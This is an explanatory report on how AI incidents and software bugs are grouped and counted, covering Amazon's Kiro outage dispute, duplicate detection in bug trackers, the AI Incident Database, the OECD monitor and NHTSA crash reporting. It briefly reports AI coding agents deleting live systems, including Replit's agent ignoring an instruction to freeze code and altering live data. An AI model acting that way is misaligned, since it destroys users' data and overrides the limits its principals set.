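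People can make the same mistake, but AI agents may make it more often. Suppose engineers with these permissions wrongly delete a live system in one task out of 100,000, and agents do so in one out of 10,000. Handing the work to agents would then make such outages ten times as frequent, even though each outage would still require the bad permissions. Amazon said it had seen no evidence that mistakes were more common with AI tools, but it didn't give the numbers of tasks and mistakes needed to check this.

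The machine-written entry in the OECD's monitor, *Amazon AWS Outages Linked to Autonomous AI Coding Tool* (2026), makes the opposite mistake. It describes Kiro's changes as "unauthorized" and its malfunction as the direct cause. Nobody may have intended Kiro to delete anything, but the engineers had let it make changes and the system accepted its commands. Kiro's session log and exact permissions would show whether it ignored an instruction or did something its user had approved. Amazon reviews such incidents internally but hasn't published either record.

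A similar argument broke out in March over several outages of Amazon's online store. According to Fortune (2026), an internal document at first listed "Gen-AI assisted changes" as a factor in a "trend of incidents", but someone deleted the reference before the meeting where staff were to discuss it. That could have been a correction or an attempt to protect Amazon's AI products. Amazon said that AI-written code had caused none of the outages and that only one involved an AI tool at all. In that one, an engineer followed bad advice that the tool had drawn from an outdated internal wiki. Amazon still called the cause "unrelated to AI", which is hard to accept because the wiki, the tool, the engineer's trust in the tool and the systems that let the mistake spread all contributed.

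Amazon also said the store outages were unrelated to one another and didn't involve AWS. The OECD's *AI-Assisted Code Changes Cause Major Outages at Amazon* (2026) puts outages of the store and of AWS in one entry and attributes them all to AI-assisted code. If Amazon's account is correct, the entry wrongly merges separate incidents and also misattributes their cause.

### The outages of November 2026

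Between November 11 and 17, 2026, seven large organizations had outages. *Tech outages are piling up, and AI is raising the stakes* (Grantham-Philips, Chan and Huamani, 2026) collected the explanations for them.

| Date | Organization | What failed | Stated cause |
|---|---|---|---|
| November 11 | Microsoft | Email, Teams and Copilot | Hidden defect in a network fix that Microsoft began installing in the summer |
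| November 13 | Federal Aviation Administration | Flights nationwide, for over four hours | Malfunction in its network |
| November 16 | United Airlines | Departing flights | System outage |
| November 16 | JPMorgan Chase | Payments | Software bug that affected internal hardware |
| November 17 | Apple | App Store, Apple Music and AppleCare | Internal update |
| November 17 | Marriott | Sign-ins | Technical issue |
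| November 17 | National Security Agency (NSA) | Internal classified network | Scheduled maintenance |

Many people suspected a common cause, and AI was an obvious candidate. On November 18 The Week published *Are AI-driven outages the new normal?* (Mathis, 2026). The government said there was "zero" indication that the outages were linked or that attackers had caused them, and the companies said much the same. Microsoft denied that "AI / agents" had caused its outage. These organizations were describing their own failures, and several of their explanations, such as "technical issue", are too vague to rule much out. But nobody has produced evidence of a common cause.

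Seven outages in a week are less remarkable than they seem. If outages large enough for national news happened twice a week on average, independently of each other, the chance of seven or more in any given week would be about 0.5%, but the chance of at least one such week in a year would be about 21%. Reporters also pay more attention once a pattern seems to be forming. Trouble signing in to a hotel chain's website would probably not have made national news in a quieter week.

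AI does have an indirect connection to the NSA's outage. AI had recently helped to find serious security flaws in PHP, a programming language behind many websites, and organizations were rushing to repair them. Jay Clayton, the director of national intelligence, said that some systems did "not come back up" after these repairs, and that this had happened at the NSA. So AI may have helped to find the flaw whose repair led to the outage. Whether this makes the outage an AI incident depends on the tracker's test for AI involvement, but it does not mean that an AI system failed.

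## Finding duplicates in software trackers

People looking for a common cause of the November outages had only seven events to compare, while a large software tracker holds hundreds of thousands of reports, many of them about a fault already on file. Bettenburg and colleagues cite an earlier count in which about 30% of Mozilla's reports and 20% of Eclipse's were duplicates.

### What duplicates add

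*The bug report duplication problem*, a study of private and open-source projects, found that analyzing a duplicate report can take more than 20 minutes. But when Bettenburg and colleagues surveyed developers, few considered duplicates a serious problem, and some said the extra information in them helped them fix bugs faster.

To measure that information, the researchers took 211,843 reports filed about Eclipse between October 2001 and December 2007. Developers had marked 27,838 of them as duplicates of 16,511 main reports. The researchers counted what each main report contained, both alone and with its duplicates merged into it.

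| Average per main report | Alone | With duplicates |
|---|---|---|
| Reporters | 1.00 | 2.41 |
| Operating systems | 1.00 | 1.63 |
| Software versions | 0.93 | 1.41 |
| Different screenshots | 0.14 | 0.28 |
| Different stack traces | 0.24 | 0.53 |

A stack trace lists the functions that were running when a program failed, so a second trace from the same bug can narrow down which functions might be causing it. Likewise, if a supposed Windows bug also occurs on Linux, the developer can stop searching the Windows-specific code.

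The gains were modest, though. Each main report had 1.7 duplicates on average, so it took about six duplicates to add one new stack trace. The researchers didn't measure whether the extra material made repairs any faster, and they acknowledge that it could distract developers. The duplicates did help with assigning reports to developers. A program trained only on main reports had the right developer among its top five guesses 50.8% of the time, compared with 56.0% when it was also trained on duplicates.

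Developers typically closed duplicates and ignored their contents. One user complained of writing an "exceptionally detailed bug report" that was then marked as a duplicate of a much worse one. Bettenburg and colleagues want trackers to merge the contents of duplicates so that developers can see everything in one place. Linking the reports achieves nearly the same thing and is easier to undo if the bugs turn out to be different.

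Some duplicates add no information. In Eclipse's tracker, 521 duplicates probably came from people who clicked the submit button more than once, and one user filed 40 reports within a minute. In *Cody plugin opening multiple issues on Github at once*, mdhender suspected that a coding plugin had opened more than 80 tickets after a single click on an error message. Other duplicates are a sign of poor search tools. For example, 33 people reported the same Eclipse memory problem over almost 900 days. Some people also resubmit a report on purpose because nobody has fixed the bug.

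### The steps of detection

A program that looks for duplicates first reduces each report to features it can compare. The simplest features are words. The program drops common words such as "the" and shortens the rest so that "crashes" matches "crashed". It gives rare words more weight, because two reports that mention Bluetooth are more likely to be duplicates than two that mention an error. It may also convert each text into an embedding, a list of numbers that is similar for texts with similar meanings. Stack traces, product names and version numbers are also useful features.

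The program then retrieves a short list of likely matches. It can't examine every pair closely, because 10,000 reports make 10,000 × 9,999 ÷ 2 = 49,995,000 pairs. A person who needed ten seconds for each would have to work day and night for almost 16 years. A language model is faster, but in *PROBE*, judging 180,287 pairs with one cost $1,007, or a little over half a cent each. At that price, judging all the pairs would cost about $279,000. Comparing one new report with 10,000 old ones would cost about $56, compared with about 11 cents for the 20 likeliest matches.

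Next, a person or a language model judges each pair on the list. If two reports match, someone has to choose the main report. Under Mozilla's guidelines, this was the one closer to a fix, even if the other was older. In Eclipse's tracker, 31% of the main reports were newer than at least one of their duplicates.

Links can also form chains. If A is a duplicate of B, and B of C, the tracker should list A under C. Chaining makes a wrong link more harmful. Suppose a tracker has correctly grouped 20 reports of one fault and 20 of another, which makes 380 correct pairs. One wrong link between the groups merges them into a group of 40 reports with 780 pairs, 400 of them wrong, so precision falls from 100% to 49%.

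That is one reason for a last step in which the people who filed the reports can object. They may know something that isn't in the text, for example that they already have the version with the supposed fix.

### Old and new methods in 2022

By 2022 researchers had built several neural networks to find duplicates but had tested them mostly on reports from 2014 or earlier, all from one kind of tracker. *Duplicate Bug Report Detection* (Zhang, Han and colleagues, 2022) compared five research tools on newer reports from six projects that used three kinds of tracker. The tools learned from reports filed in 2018 and 2019. For each duplicate filed in 2020, they ranked the reports of the preceding year by how likely each was to match.

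The best tool overall was REP, a formula about ten years old that compares words and a few form fields. Its recall within ten suggestions was on average 22.3% higher than that of SABD, the strongest of the neural networks. SABD did better on the code editor VS Code and about as well on Mozilla. Those two projects had the most reports, so SABD probably needed more examples than the smaller trackers provided. The search function built into Mozilla's tracker, which only matches words in titles, beat two of the neural networks on all six projects.

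REP relied mostly on the text. On Eclipse, it found 72.1% of duplicates within ten suggestions. This fell to 57.3% without the descriptions and 61.3% without the titles, but only to 69.8% without the product name. On Mozilla's tracker, REP took a quarter of a second per report, while SABD took almost 13 seconds, which is too slow to show suggestions as someone types.

The best tool for each project found only 40% to 60% of duplicates within five suggestions. The test also doesn't measure false alarms, because it uses only reports known to be duplicates. About 7% of VS Code's reports were duplicates. At that rate, a tool with 50% recall that makes five suggestions for each of 1,000 new reports would find a match for 35 of the 70 duplicates and make five wrong suggestions for each of the 930 reports that have no match. People can ignore wrong suggestions, but a program that closes tickets has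 to detect when there is no match.

Zhang and colleagues also examined 50 duplicates that the three best tools had missed. Some descriptions were too short or consisted mostly of web addresses. Others mixed system details, code and instructions that the tools treated as ordinary prose. In one pair of VS Code reports, one person wrote that something overlapped and the other wrote that the program loaded it twice, but their screenshots showed the same bug. The hardest cases were different failures caused by the same fault.

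Similar wording can be just as misleading. *Cutting Away the Confusion From Crowdtesting* (Wang, Li and colleagues, 2018) describes two reports about a sports app. Both testers pressed a sharing button to post their rope-skipping record to the same social network, and both said nothing happened, though one also saw a failure notice. The screenshots showed that one tester was sharing a ranking and the other a detailed record, and these were separate bugs. The paper presents a tool that compares screenshots as well as text, and also lists earlier methods. One from 2008 found 93% of Firefox duplicates within ten suggestions by adding information about what the program did while it ran. Few bug reports include such information, but a company that runs an AI service can often get it from its own logs.

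### A filter and a language model in 2026

*PROBE*, published in October 2026, matches bugs that coding agents had found to bugs that maintainers had fixed. A filter that needs little compute first calculates six scores for each pair. One measures how much the reported lines of code overlap, two compare embeddings, and three compare words, names and function calls. If any score reaches its threshold, the pair goes to a language model. The filter is lenient because the model can reject a false match later but can't recover a pair that the filter has thrown out.

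The researchers chose the thresholds using 3,770 pairs, 217 of which the language model had confirmed as duplicates. They then tested the filter on other pairs, and it kept 472 of the 474 duplicates (99.6%). The language model probably labeled these duplicates too. If so, the result shows that the filter rarely discards pairs the model would accept, which is slightly different from rarely discarding true duplicates.

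The model, Google's Gemini 3.5 Flash, decides whether a single fix would resolve both bugs. In a separate test, the filter passed only 2.7% of 17,177 pairs, but these included all 67 matches that experts had validated. Over five runs, the model averaged 98.8% precision and 97.6% recall. All of its errors were on three pairs for which the right answer was debatable.

This is far better than the results from 2022, but the task was easier. Coding agents had written the reports in a fixed format, with a file name, line numbers and a piece of the code. Three of the filter's six scores require these details, which a customer of a hosted chatbot can't provide. It is also much harder to judge whether two bugs share a root cause when the reports describe only symptoms.

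### Suggestions and automatic closing

The least intrusive use of duplicate detection is to warn people before they file a report. GitHub introduced a preview of this feature in June 2026, described in *Detecting Duplicate Issues*. It lists up to three possible matches as someone fills in the form for a new issue, and the person can look at them or continue.

*Claude Code Issue Tracker* (azkore, 2026), an analysis that Claude researched and wrote from public records, describes how the public tracker for Claude Code handles possible duplicates. After someone files a ticket, Claude searches for similar ones and posts a comment listing up to three. Another program closes the ticket three days later unless its author has given that comment a thumbs-down. A week after closing, a third program locks the ticket so that nobody can add to it.

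By March 14, 2026, 10,069 tickets, or 38% of all closed tickets, had been closed with the "duplicate" label. Some automation is hard to avoid, because people were filing about 2,000 tickets a week, and spending five minutes looking for duplicates of each one would occupy four people full-time. But the number of closures doesn't show how many were correct. A ticket's author who doesn't object within three days may agree with the bot or may not have seen its comment.

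azkore's main complaint is that these rules can create a loop. A program closes and locks a report of a bug that nobody has fixed. The user still has the bug and can't comment, so they file a new ticket, which the bot then matches to the locked one.

One example is a fault that made renamed conversations lose their names in Claude Code's list of past sessions. At least 12 tickets concerned this fault or related ones, and four were closed as duplicates. Users worked out that the program looked for the name only near the end of a file, so a few more messages could push the name out of range. They also proposed fixes, but none of the 12 tickets had a visible reply from anyone known to work at Anthropic. Staff may have been working on the problem privately, as azkore acknowledges. Still, closing a duplicate is harmless only if the main ticket stays open and someone reads it.

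One of Anthropic's programs had been closing tickets for inactivity even after users replied to its warning. Anthropic changed the program to skip any ticket with a later comment from a person or at least ten upvotes. But for suspected duplicates, the only protection against closure azkore mentions is a thumbs-down from the ticket's author.

### The Next.js backlog

The maintainers of Next.js, a toolkit for building websites, had also tried closing tickets that nobody had touched for a long time, but this closed some that they should have kept open. *How we closed 1,500 GitHub issues in one month* (Hernanz, 2026) explains that in August 2026 they had an AI agent investigate all 2,244 tickets in the backlog.

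The agent spent an average of 30 minutes on each ticket. It read the discussion, searched for related tickets and code changes, and if necessary tried to reproduce the bug in the reported version and in newer ones. It then looked for evidence against its own conclusion. The agent couldn't close tickets, so maintainers read its evidence and decided which to close. By September 4 they had closed 1,462 tickets, including some outside this review. They closed 278 as duplicates and 543 because the bug was already fixed.

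Anyone who had filed or commented on a ticket could reopen it within 14 days by replying with a reason. This is a better appeal than a thumbs-down because the reason gives maintainers something to check. People reopened only three of the 1,462 tickets. Hernanz takes this as a sign that most decisions were right, which is probably true, but the error rate could be well above 0.2%. The 14 days had not yet run out for tickets closed after August 21, and many people who filed old reports have probably stopped following them. If only one in ten people affected by a wrong closure objected, three reopened tickets would suggest about 30 wrong closures, or 2%. The maintainers could get a better estimate by having someone reinvestigate a random sample of the closed tickets.

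They have since started letting agents close up to 25 tickets a week. If the first agent gives a ticket a confidence score of at least 80, a second agent looks for reasons to keep it open, and the ticket closes only if both agree. This should catch some errors, though two agents that read the same misleading discussion may well make the same mistake.

### Foreign words, forgetfulness and usage limits

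Two cases from Claude and Codex show how merging reports by symptom can go wrong. Both assistants sometimes switched languages mid-answer, Claude because of misconfigured servers and Codex because of a bug in its constrained sampling. Claude Code's forgetfulness and users reaching their usage limits too quickly seemed unrelated, but probably came from one caching bug.

A simple way to measure how similar the text of two reports is is to divide the number of words they share by the number of distinct words in the two combined, ignoring small words such as "the" and "my". The reports in this table are invented.

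| First report | Second report | Similarity | Same fault? |
|---|---|---|---|
| The assistant switched from English to Thai in the middle of an answer | The assistant switched from English to Korean in the middle of an answer | 5 ÷ 7 = 71% | No |
| Claude forgets why it edited my files and repeats itself | My usage limit ran out after an hour of light work | 0 ÷ 11 = 0% | Yes |

No similarity threshold handles both pairs correctly. If a tracker merges reports that are at least 50% similar, it gets both wrong. Raising the threshold to 80% keeps the first pair apart but still leaves the second unmerged, and a threshold low enough to merge the second pair would merge everything.

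More advanced methods have the same difficulty. An embedding can match "forgets" with "loses track", but it should place forgetfulness far from usage limits, since the two complaints mean different things. A language model might suggest that a caching bug could cause both, but it could just as easily suggest separate causes. Sorting by product would separate the first pair but wouldn't link the second pair.

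Sorting by company isn't reliable either. In February 2024 ChatGPT began writing nonsense. OpenAI's *Unexpected responses from ChatGPT* (2024) traces the fault to software that gave incorrect results on certain arrangements of graphics chips. A complaint about that fault could look much like one about Codex suddenly writing in Korean, and both would go to OpenAI.

Showing reports with similar symptoms together can still be useful. In September 2025 Anthropic used a single public record, "Model output quality", to announce that it had found several root causes and dealt with each. This gave customers who had noticed bad answers one place to look for news, but the engineers still needed a separate ticket for each cause.

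Anthropic needed its own records to link the second pair of reports. If both users had left a conversation idle for more than an hour, and every later request had missed the cache, a shared fault would be likely. Engineers could confirm it by leaving a conversation idle for an hour and resuming it in version 2.1.101, which fixed the bug. If Claude remembered its reasoning and the limit drained at the normal rate, one fix would have solved both problems.

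Even so, merging every complaint about limits into that ticket would be a mistake. *Claude Code is hitting limits fast* describes how a Reddit user reverse-engineered the program and reported two bugs that could drain limits, one of which broke the cache when a conversation touched on certain subjects. Heavy use also drains a limit without any bug. Anthropic's staff would therefore have to check each complaint for the idle hour before linking it to the caching bug.

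## Counting events: the AI Incident Database and US crash reports

Unlike software developers, the editors of public databases seldom learn what fixed a failure, so they group reports by event, such as a crash, a deleted database or a wrongful arrest. Their totals depend heavily on how they group the reports. The AI Incident Database's incident numbers had reached 1,618 by the end of July 2026 (Atherton, 2026), while the OECD monitor listed about 17,000 incidents and hazards in September 2026.

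### Reports, incidents, issues and variants

When the AI Incident Database opened in November 2020, it contained only incidents, each supported by one or more reports. Two years later it had more than 300 incidents and 2,000 reports, along with a backlog of submissions about risks that hadn't yet hurt anyone. In *Indexing AI Risks with Incidents, Issues, and Variants* (2022), McGregor, Paeth and Lam proposed admitting these submissions as "issues". The idea comes from computer security, which distinguishes a weakness in web server software from an event in which a server exposes private data. When McGregor and colleagues announced the change, they explained that research showing that small changes to a street sign can fool a machine-learning system is an issue because nobody has yet exploited the weakness.

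The same proposal introduced variants to deal with failures that happen repeatedly. The database had received at least nine reports about Israeli forces using facial recognition on Palestinians at checkpoints, but none described a known misidentification. If someone later documented every misidentification, the editors could describe the first as an incident and list the others under it as variants, rather than write hundreds of nearly identical records. A label such as AIID:500.3 would identify variant 3 of incident 500.

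The *Editorial and Research Guide for the AI Incident Database* (Atherton and McGregor, 2026) keeps the categories of report, incident and variant in the rules of October 2026. A report is evidence, and an incident is the editors' own short account of what happened. A variant must involve the same AI system as a known incident and have "substantially similar" causes and harms. The 2022 definition required the same causes, so the new wording lets editors file more events as variants.

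### Five questions and a test of cause

Before opening an incident, an editor asks five questions. The bank example below is invented, and the others follow the guide.

| Question | A submission that fails it |
|---|---|
| Is there a specific event? | An article warning that AI could spread propaganda |
| Does the source identify an AI system? | A story about a "computer error" at a bank, with no further detail |
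| Did the AI help to cause the harm? | A leak of staff data from a company's AI program, through ordinary access controls |
| Was there harm or a credible near harm? | A chatbot's wrong answer that nobody relied on |
| Is the evidence adequate? | A screenshot that nobody can trace to its source |

A near harm is an event that could easily have hurt someone if something outside the system hadn't prevented it. It is a near harm if a robot moves dangerously until a worker cuts the power, but usually not if the robot detects the problem and shuts itself down.

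To judge whether the AI was a cause, the guide suggests imagining the event without the AI's action, output, omission or authority. If the same harm would probably have happened in much the same way, the event doesn't belong in the database. The AI doesn't have to be the only or main cause.

This settles part of the argument over Amazon's coding agent Kiro. The test is whether an engineer probably would have deleted that system that day without Kiro, and nothing suggests that one would have, even if one could have. The outage might still not meet the harm criterion, since Amazon says no customer asked about it.

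The test works less well when AI's part in the event is remote. The National Security Agency's outage in November 2026 apparently resulted from the repair of a software flaw that AI had helped to find. Without AI, the agency might not have been making the repair, so the outage could pass the test if an editor applies it literally. The guide also requires the AI to have played an important role in the chain of events, which probably rules out the outage, but editors have to judge what counts as "important".

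The test can also exclude too many events. McGregor and colleagues point out that guards at a checkpoint might harm the same people even without facial recognition. The event could then fail the test even if the software had contributed to it.

An editor needs only one adequate source, and the database records allegations without deciding whether they are true. Under the guide, editors should revise the record, and possibly reclassify or remove it, if later reporting undermines a central claim. The NTSB's finding that Autopilot had no known part in the 2021 Tesla crash in Spring, Texas, would be a good reason to do so.

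### Why complaints about model quality rarely count

The guide normally excludes "routine downtime, degraded performance, or ordinary customer inconvenience" unless there is evidence of meaningful effects. Most complaints about Claude and Codex, including correct ones, therefore never enter the database. Anthropic's 2025 routing fault wouldn't qualify just because it affected many Claude Code users, since the guide warns editors not to use scale as a substitute for harm.

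A decline in a model's performance can cause an incident. If a faulty update made a coding assistant delete a clinic's appointment records and patients missed treatment, the database's editors could include the event because patients were harmed. An outage that interrupted emergency care would qualify for the same reason.

The exclusion may not always have been this strict in practice. *AI Incident Roundup* (Atherton, 2025) mentions "platform regressions" among the subjects of incidents added from August to October 2025. But anyone who searches the database for evidence that AI products get worse after release will find little, whether or not the products do get worse.

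### A robotaxi blocks an ambulance

In July 2026 the head of NHTSA, the US road-safety agency, said that self-driving car companies must quickly address a "clear pattern" of interference with emergency vehicles (Claims Journal, *Companies Must Address Self-Driving Car Interference With Emergency Vehicles, NHTSA Says*, 2026). Popa (2026) reported in *NHTSA demands autonomous vehicle companies fix first responder interference* that the agency wanted solutions by the end of the month. A statement about a pattern that identifies no particular obstruction would probably count as an issue in the AI Incident Database, while a documented obstruction can be an incident. The guide uses a documented obstruction to explain how to group sources. The details that follow are invented.

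On March 3 a robotaxi stops in a narrow street and blocks an ambulance for six minutes, and a local newspaper reports it. An editor searches the database for the company, the place and distinctive phrases, and finds no existing record. The event is specific, the car was driving itself, and the ambulance would have got through if the car hadn't blocked it. The guide normally treats interference with an emergency response as enough harm, so the editor doesn't need evidence that a patient got worse. The editor opens a new incident. If a traffic jam had already blocked the street, the obstruction would probably fail the test of cause.

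A second newspaper covers the story the next day, and in late March a regulator opens an investigation. Because the article and the regulator's notice concern the same event, the editor adds both to the existing record, which now has three reports of one incident. The investigation is also a "response", a concrete action that someone took because of the incident.

On April 5 the same model of car blocks another ambulance, and one newspaper reports it. This is a new event, so the editor can't file the article as a fourth report on the first obstruction. If the driving system was the same, the car stopped for much the same reason, and the harm was similar, the editor would normally file the new event as a variant. The total is then four reports, one incident and one variant.

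However, two failures in the same model of car may involve different systems or have different causes. The company may have replaced the driving software in March without renaming it. Or the first car may have failed to recognize a siren, while the second lost contact with its remote operators. In either case, the editor should probably open a second incident and mark the two as related. If a newspaper wrongly blames siren detection for both failures, the editor can end up recording the second as a variant of the first.

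Editors may also open a separate incident when listing an event as a variant would hide something important, such as a different location or official response. They have often kept such events apart, and *Lessons for Editors of AI Incidents from the AI Incident Database* (Paeth, Atherton and colleagues, 2024) describes multiple entries for accidents with the same car models and systems. Sometimes editors can't separate the events because an investigation report covers a group of accidents without enough detail about each.

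### Campaigns and long-running harms

Some harms have no clear beginning or end. Dutch authorities wrongly accused families of tax fraud, partly because of a discriminatory algorithm, and many children went into foster care. Paeth and colleagues describe how hard it is to decide whether to count this as a single incident or one for each family. It is also unclear when the algorithm first affected the decisions, so even a single incident is hard to assign to a year.

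The 2026 guide allows two levels of record for coordinated campaigns. Suppose a group publishes 200 AI-generated videos before an election, and one of them, a fake resignation speech by the finance minister, makes the currency fall. Editors can open one incident for the campaign and another for the speech, which has its own date, victim and consequences. They shouldn't open a separate incident for each of the other 199 videos just because it exists.

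This makes the speech easier to find but complicates counting, because the speech contributes to both incidents. One newspaper article can also support both records, so adding up the reports attached to each incident would count that article twice.

### The OECD's automatic grouping of news

The OECD's monitor uses software for the work that editors do at the AI Incident Database. According to the OECD's *Overview and methodology of the AI Incidents and Hazards Monitor*, a company called Event Registry collects more than 150,000 news articles a day and groups those about the same event. The monitor takes the groups that mention AI, about 1,000 a day, and uses two language models to sort them into incidents, hazards and unrelated events. An incident has caused harm, while a hazard could plausibly lead to it. Some near harms that the AI Incident Database calls incidents would therefore be hazards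 under the monitor's definitions.

The models then classify each article, and the event takes the most common label. If two of three articles describe a hazard, the event counts as a hazard, even if the third article is the only one that reports an injury. Another model writes a title and summary from three articles. Finally, the monitor finds the ten existing events with the most similar summaries, and a model decides whether the new event belongs with any of them.

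Articles can join an event for only four days. The OECD acknowledges that later articles are likely to be mistakenly recorded as a separate event. In the ambulance example, news of the regulator's investigation in late March would probably create a second event unless the similarity check merged it with the first. In April, the check could make the opposite mistake and merge the second obstruction with the first, because the summaries would be almost identical. The monitor could therefore count one, two or three events.

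It is also unclear how many events the monitor adds. According to the methodology page, it finds around 10 incidents and hazards a day, but the page later gives an average of 30. Over a year, these rates would add up to about 3,700 and 11,000 respectively.

### Linking the US crash reports

Since 2021, NHTSA's *Standing General Order on Crash Reporting* has required companies to report certain crashes involving automated driving systems, which do all the driving under certain conditions, or driver assistance, which a person must supervise. A crash qualifies only if the system was on at some point during the crash or the 30 seconds before it. The company must report a qualifying crash even if it hasn't verified the facts or disagrees with them.

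At first, the rules could require several companies to report the same crash. Auto Innovators (2021), a trade group for carmakers, warned that one crash could lead to four reports, from the carmaker and three suppliers. It estimated that 3,400 driver-assistance crashes a year would produce at least 6,800 reports. In a summary of its early data, NHTSA cautioned that the number of reports "is not a meaningful safety metric".

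Anyone using the data therefore has to link the reports before counting crashes. Suppose a carmaker, a software developer and an operator all report a crash in early 2025, and the carmaker later corrects its report. The public file has four rows for this crash, and keeping only the latest version of each report leaves three. NHTSA adds a field named "Same Incident ID", which should have the same value in all three rows, so they count as one crash.

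The linking can fail if a company omits the vehicle's identification number or gets it wrong. In this example, a mistake by the operator could make one crash look like two. Outsiders would have trouble correcting the mistake because NHTSA withholds the last six characters of that number and gives only the month of the crash. In the older data, a field described in NHTSA's *Standing General Order 2021-01 Incident Report* gives another clue by listing other companies that should also be reporting the crash.

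Since June 2025, generally only one company has had to report each crash, unless another has different information. In *Agency Information Collection Activities* (2026), NHTSA lists 106 companies under the order and expects 9,574 filings a year, including 445 updates. If two companies rarely report the same crash, counting every filing as a crash would overstate the total by about 5%. Under the trade group's 2021 estimate, counting this way would have at least doubled the total.

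NHTSA's forecast includes 5,425 automated-driving crashes a year, which is surprisingly high. Wiacek (2026), in *Characterization of ADS Performance by Pre-Crash Movement and Crash Type*, counted 1,493 separate crashes in the four years to June 2025. There were 434 light-vehicle crashes in the first half of 2025, a rate of fewer than 900 a year. NHTSA may expect many more driverless cars, but the agency doesn't explain the difference.

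These crash counts also include crashes whether or not the automated system caused them. In roughly 60% of crashes with the system on, the vehicle was standing still. If a driver looks at a phone and hits a robotaxi waiting at a red light, the crash can appear in NHTSA's data. It would probably fail the AI Incident Database's test, because that driver would have hit any car waiting there. The guide isn't entirely consistent, since it also says that collisions involving automated driving are ordinarily incidents.

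The blocked ambulances wouldn't appear in NHTSA's crash data, since a crash requires a physical impact. In 2026 NHTSA declined to add near misses because of the extra work for companies.

| Database | Count for the two blocked ambulances |
|---|---|
| AI Incident Database | One incident and one variant, or two incidents |
| OECD monitor | One to three events |
| NHTSA crash data | None, unless the robotaxi hit something or contributed to another vehicle's crash |

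### Entries for events that AI didn't cause

Critics also dispute what some databases count as an AI incident. The AIAAIC Repository, which covers incidents and controversies involving AI, algorithms and automation, had 1,009 incidents and 411 issues in September 2024. Agarwal and Nene (2025), in *Standardised schema and taxonomy for AI incident databases in critical digital infrastructure*, object to three of its entries. One is about smog from gas turbines at an xAI data center, and another is about industrial waste from a Microsoft data center. No AI system's output or action caused the damage in either case. Both would probably be ineligible for the AI Incident Database, since under its guide an AI company's involvement isn't enough.

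The third entry is a lawsuit accusing OpenAI and Microsoft of infringing copyright when they trained their models. Agarwal and Nene say this may not fit the OECD's definition of an AI incident. But that definition covers harm from the *development* of AI and explicitly includes breaches of intellectual property law. If the accusation is true, the case seems to fit.

AIAAIC can partly defend including the other two entries, because its definition of an AI incident, as quoted by Sidhu and colleagues, covers any sudden public event that causes or could cause harm and doesn't require AI to be the cause. The entries may be useful for studying the AI industry's environmental harm, but they shouldn't be part of a count of AI failures.

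### How counting rules change a trend

The same change in events can look like a rise or a fall, depending on the counting rule. In this invented example, robotaxis block ambulances 20 times one year and 40 times the next.

| What someone counts | Year 1 | Year 2 | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Obstructions | 20 | 40 | +100% |
| News articles (two per obstruction, then four) | 40 | 160 | +300% |
| New incidents, with repeats as variants (five new kinds of failure, then two) | 5 | 2 | −60% |
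| Incidents by the year of entry, without variants (editors find ten of the first year's events late) | 10 | 50 | +400% |
| Automatic news groups (two stories split in two, then 20) | 22 | 60 | +173% |
| Company filings (two obstructions lead to crashes with three filings each, then four with one each) | 6 | 4 | −33% |

The third row falls because a variant doesn't get a new incident number. If editors used variants whenever they could, a chart of new incidents would mostly show how often AI systems fail in new ways. A common failure could then become far more common without changing the chart.

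The choice between counting reports and counting incidents also affects measured growth in real data. By September 2024, the AI Incident Database had 759 incidents and over 3,500 reports, according to Agarwal and Nene. Compared with the rounded figures from 2022, incidents had grown by about 150% and reports by 75%.

Editors' schedules also affect the counts. The database added 101 incident numbers from August to October 2025, 109 from February to April 2026 and 148 from May to July. Atherton explains that the last batch included older events and a concentrated collection of reporting from Kosovo, so the 36% increase doesn't show that AI caused more harm that summer. For the previous batch, *AI Incident Roundup* (Atherton, 2026) describes searches of Balkan news sources for events the database had missed.

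A chart by event date avoids these bursts, but its most recent years will probably look too low until editors catch up. Our World in Data's *Global annual number of reported artificial intelligence incidents and controversies* (2025), which uses the database, warns that the numbers for past years keep changing. A company's total can also change without any new event, for example when editors merge two entries that spell its name differently.

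These effects carry over to other publications that use the database's records. MIT's *AI Incident Tracker June 2026 Update* (2026) describes a project that uses language models to sort the AI Incident Database's records by risk and severity. The 2026 World Disasters Report and Time magazine have used the project's results to report on trends. Sorting the records can't add events the editors haven't found or quality complaints they exclude.

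The OECD replaced the older machine-learning techniques in its monitor with language models in November 2024. It is reclassifying earlier events in the same way, but until it finishes, a jump in the count around that date could come from the change in method. The total also fell from about 17,104 incidents and hazards, when the site's newest entry was from August 19, 2026, to about 17,048, when the newest was from September 16. Reclassification or merging might explain the drop, though the OECD gives no reason on its site.

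Using shares instead of counts can reduce the effect of growing press coverage. *Trends in AI incidents and hazards reported by the media* sorts the monitor's events into 14 themes and compares each theme's share of coverage over time. The OECD site also reports that incidents have fallen as a share of all AI news, though their number may still have risen. For example, if incidents rise from 100 to 150 while all AI news events rise from 1,000 to 3,000, their share falls from 10% to 5%.

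In NHTSA's linked data, crashes of light vehicles rose from 148 in 2022 to 495 in 2024. These counts can't show whether driving became more dangerous, because companies don't have to report how many miles their vehicles drove. A company whose cars automatically send crash data may also report more crashes than one that has to wait for customers to complain.

New rules in June 2025 made comparisons harder still. Companies no longer have to report some minor crashes in which another vehicle hit the robotaxi and the damage was no more than $1,000. Rear-end crashes were the most common type in Wiacek's data, and in 97% of them another vehicle hit the automated one. The number of reported crashes could therefore fall even if other vehicles hit robotaxis just as often.

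## Recording a cause that may be uncertain

Once editors decide what counts as one incident, they or outside researchers can label it so that people can search and compare the records. Some sets of labels describe why a system failed, and others describe the harm. Causes are harder to label than harms because companies hold most of the evidence, while editors work mainly from news stories.

### Three sets of labels for one incident

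In *A taxonomic system for failure cause analysis of open source AI incidents*, Pittaras and McGregor (2022) proposed a set of labels called Goals, Methods and Failures. A goal is what the system was for, such as translation. A method is a technique its developers used to build it, such as a type of neural network. A failure is a technical reason the system went wrong, such as unrepresentative training data.

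The harm framework from Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology separates tangible harm, which requires an observable injury, loss or damage, from intangible harm, such as a violation of rights. On the center's form, described in the AI Incident Database's *CSETv1_Annotator-1*, annotators also record whether the incident involved AI and whether the technology can be "directly and clearly linked" to the outcome. They can answer "maybe" to either question.

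MIT categorizes both harms and their causes. The causal categories record whether a person or an AI system caused the harm, whether anyone intended it, and whether it arose before or after the system's release.

An annotator might apply the three sets to Replit's deleted database like this:

| Labels | Replit's deleted database |
|---|---|
| Goals, Methods and Failures | Goal: writing software. Method: language model. Failures: the agent could change live data; the model didn't follow the instruction to freeze the code |
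| Georgetown | AI involved: yes. Linked to the outcome: yes. Tangible harm: debatable, because Lemkin recovered the data |
| MIT causal categories | Caused by: AI. Intent: unintentional. Timing: after release |

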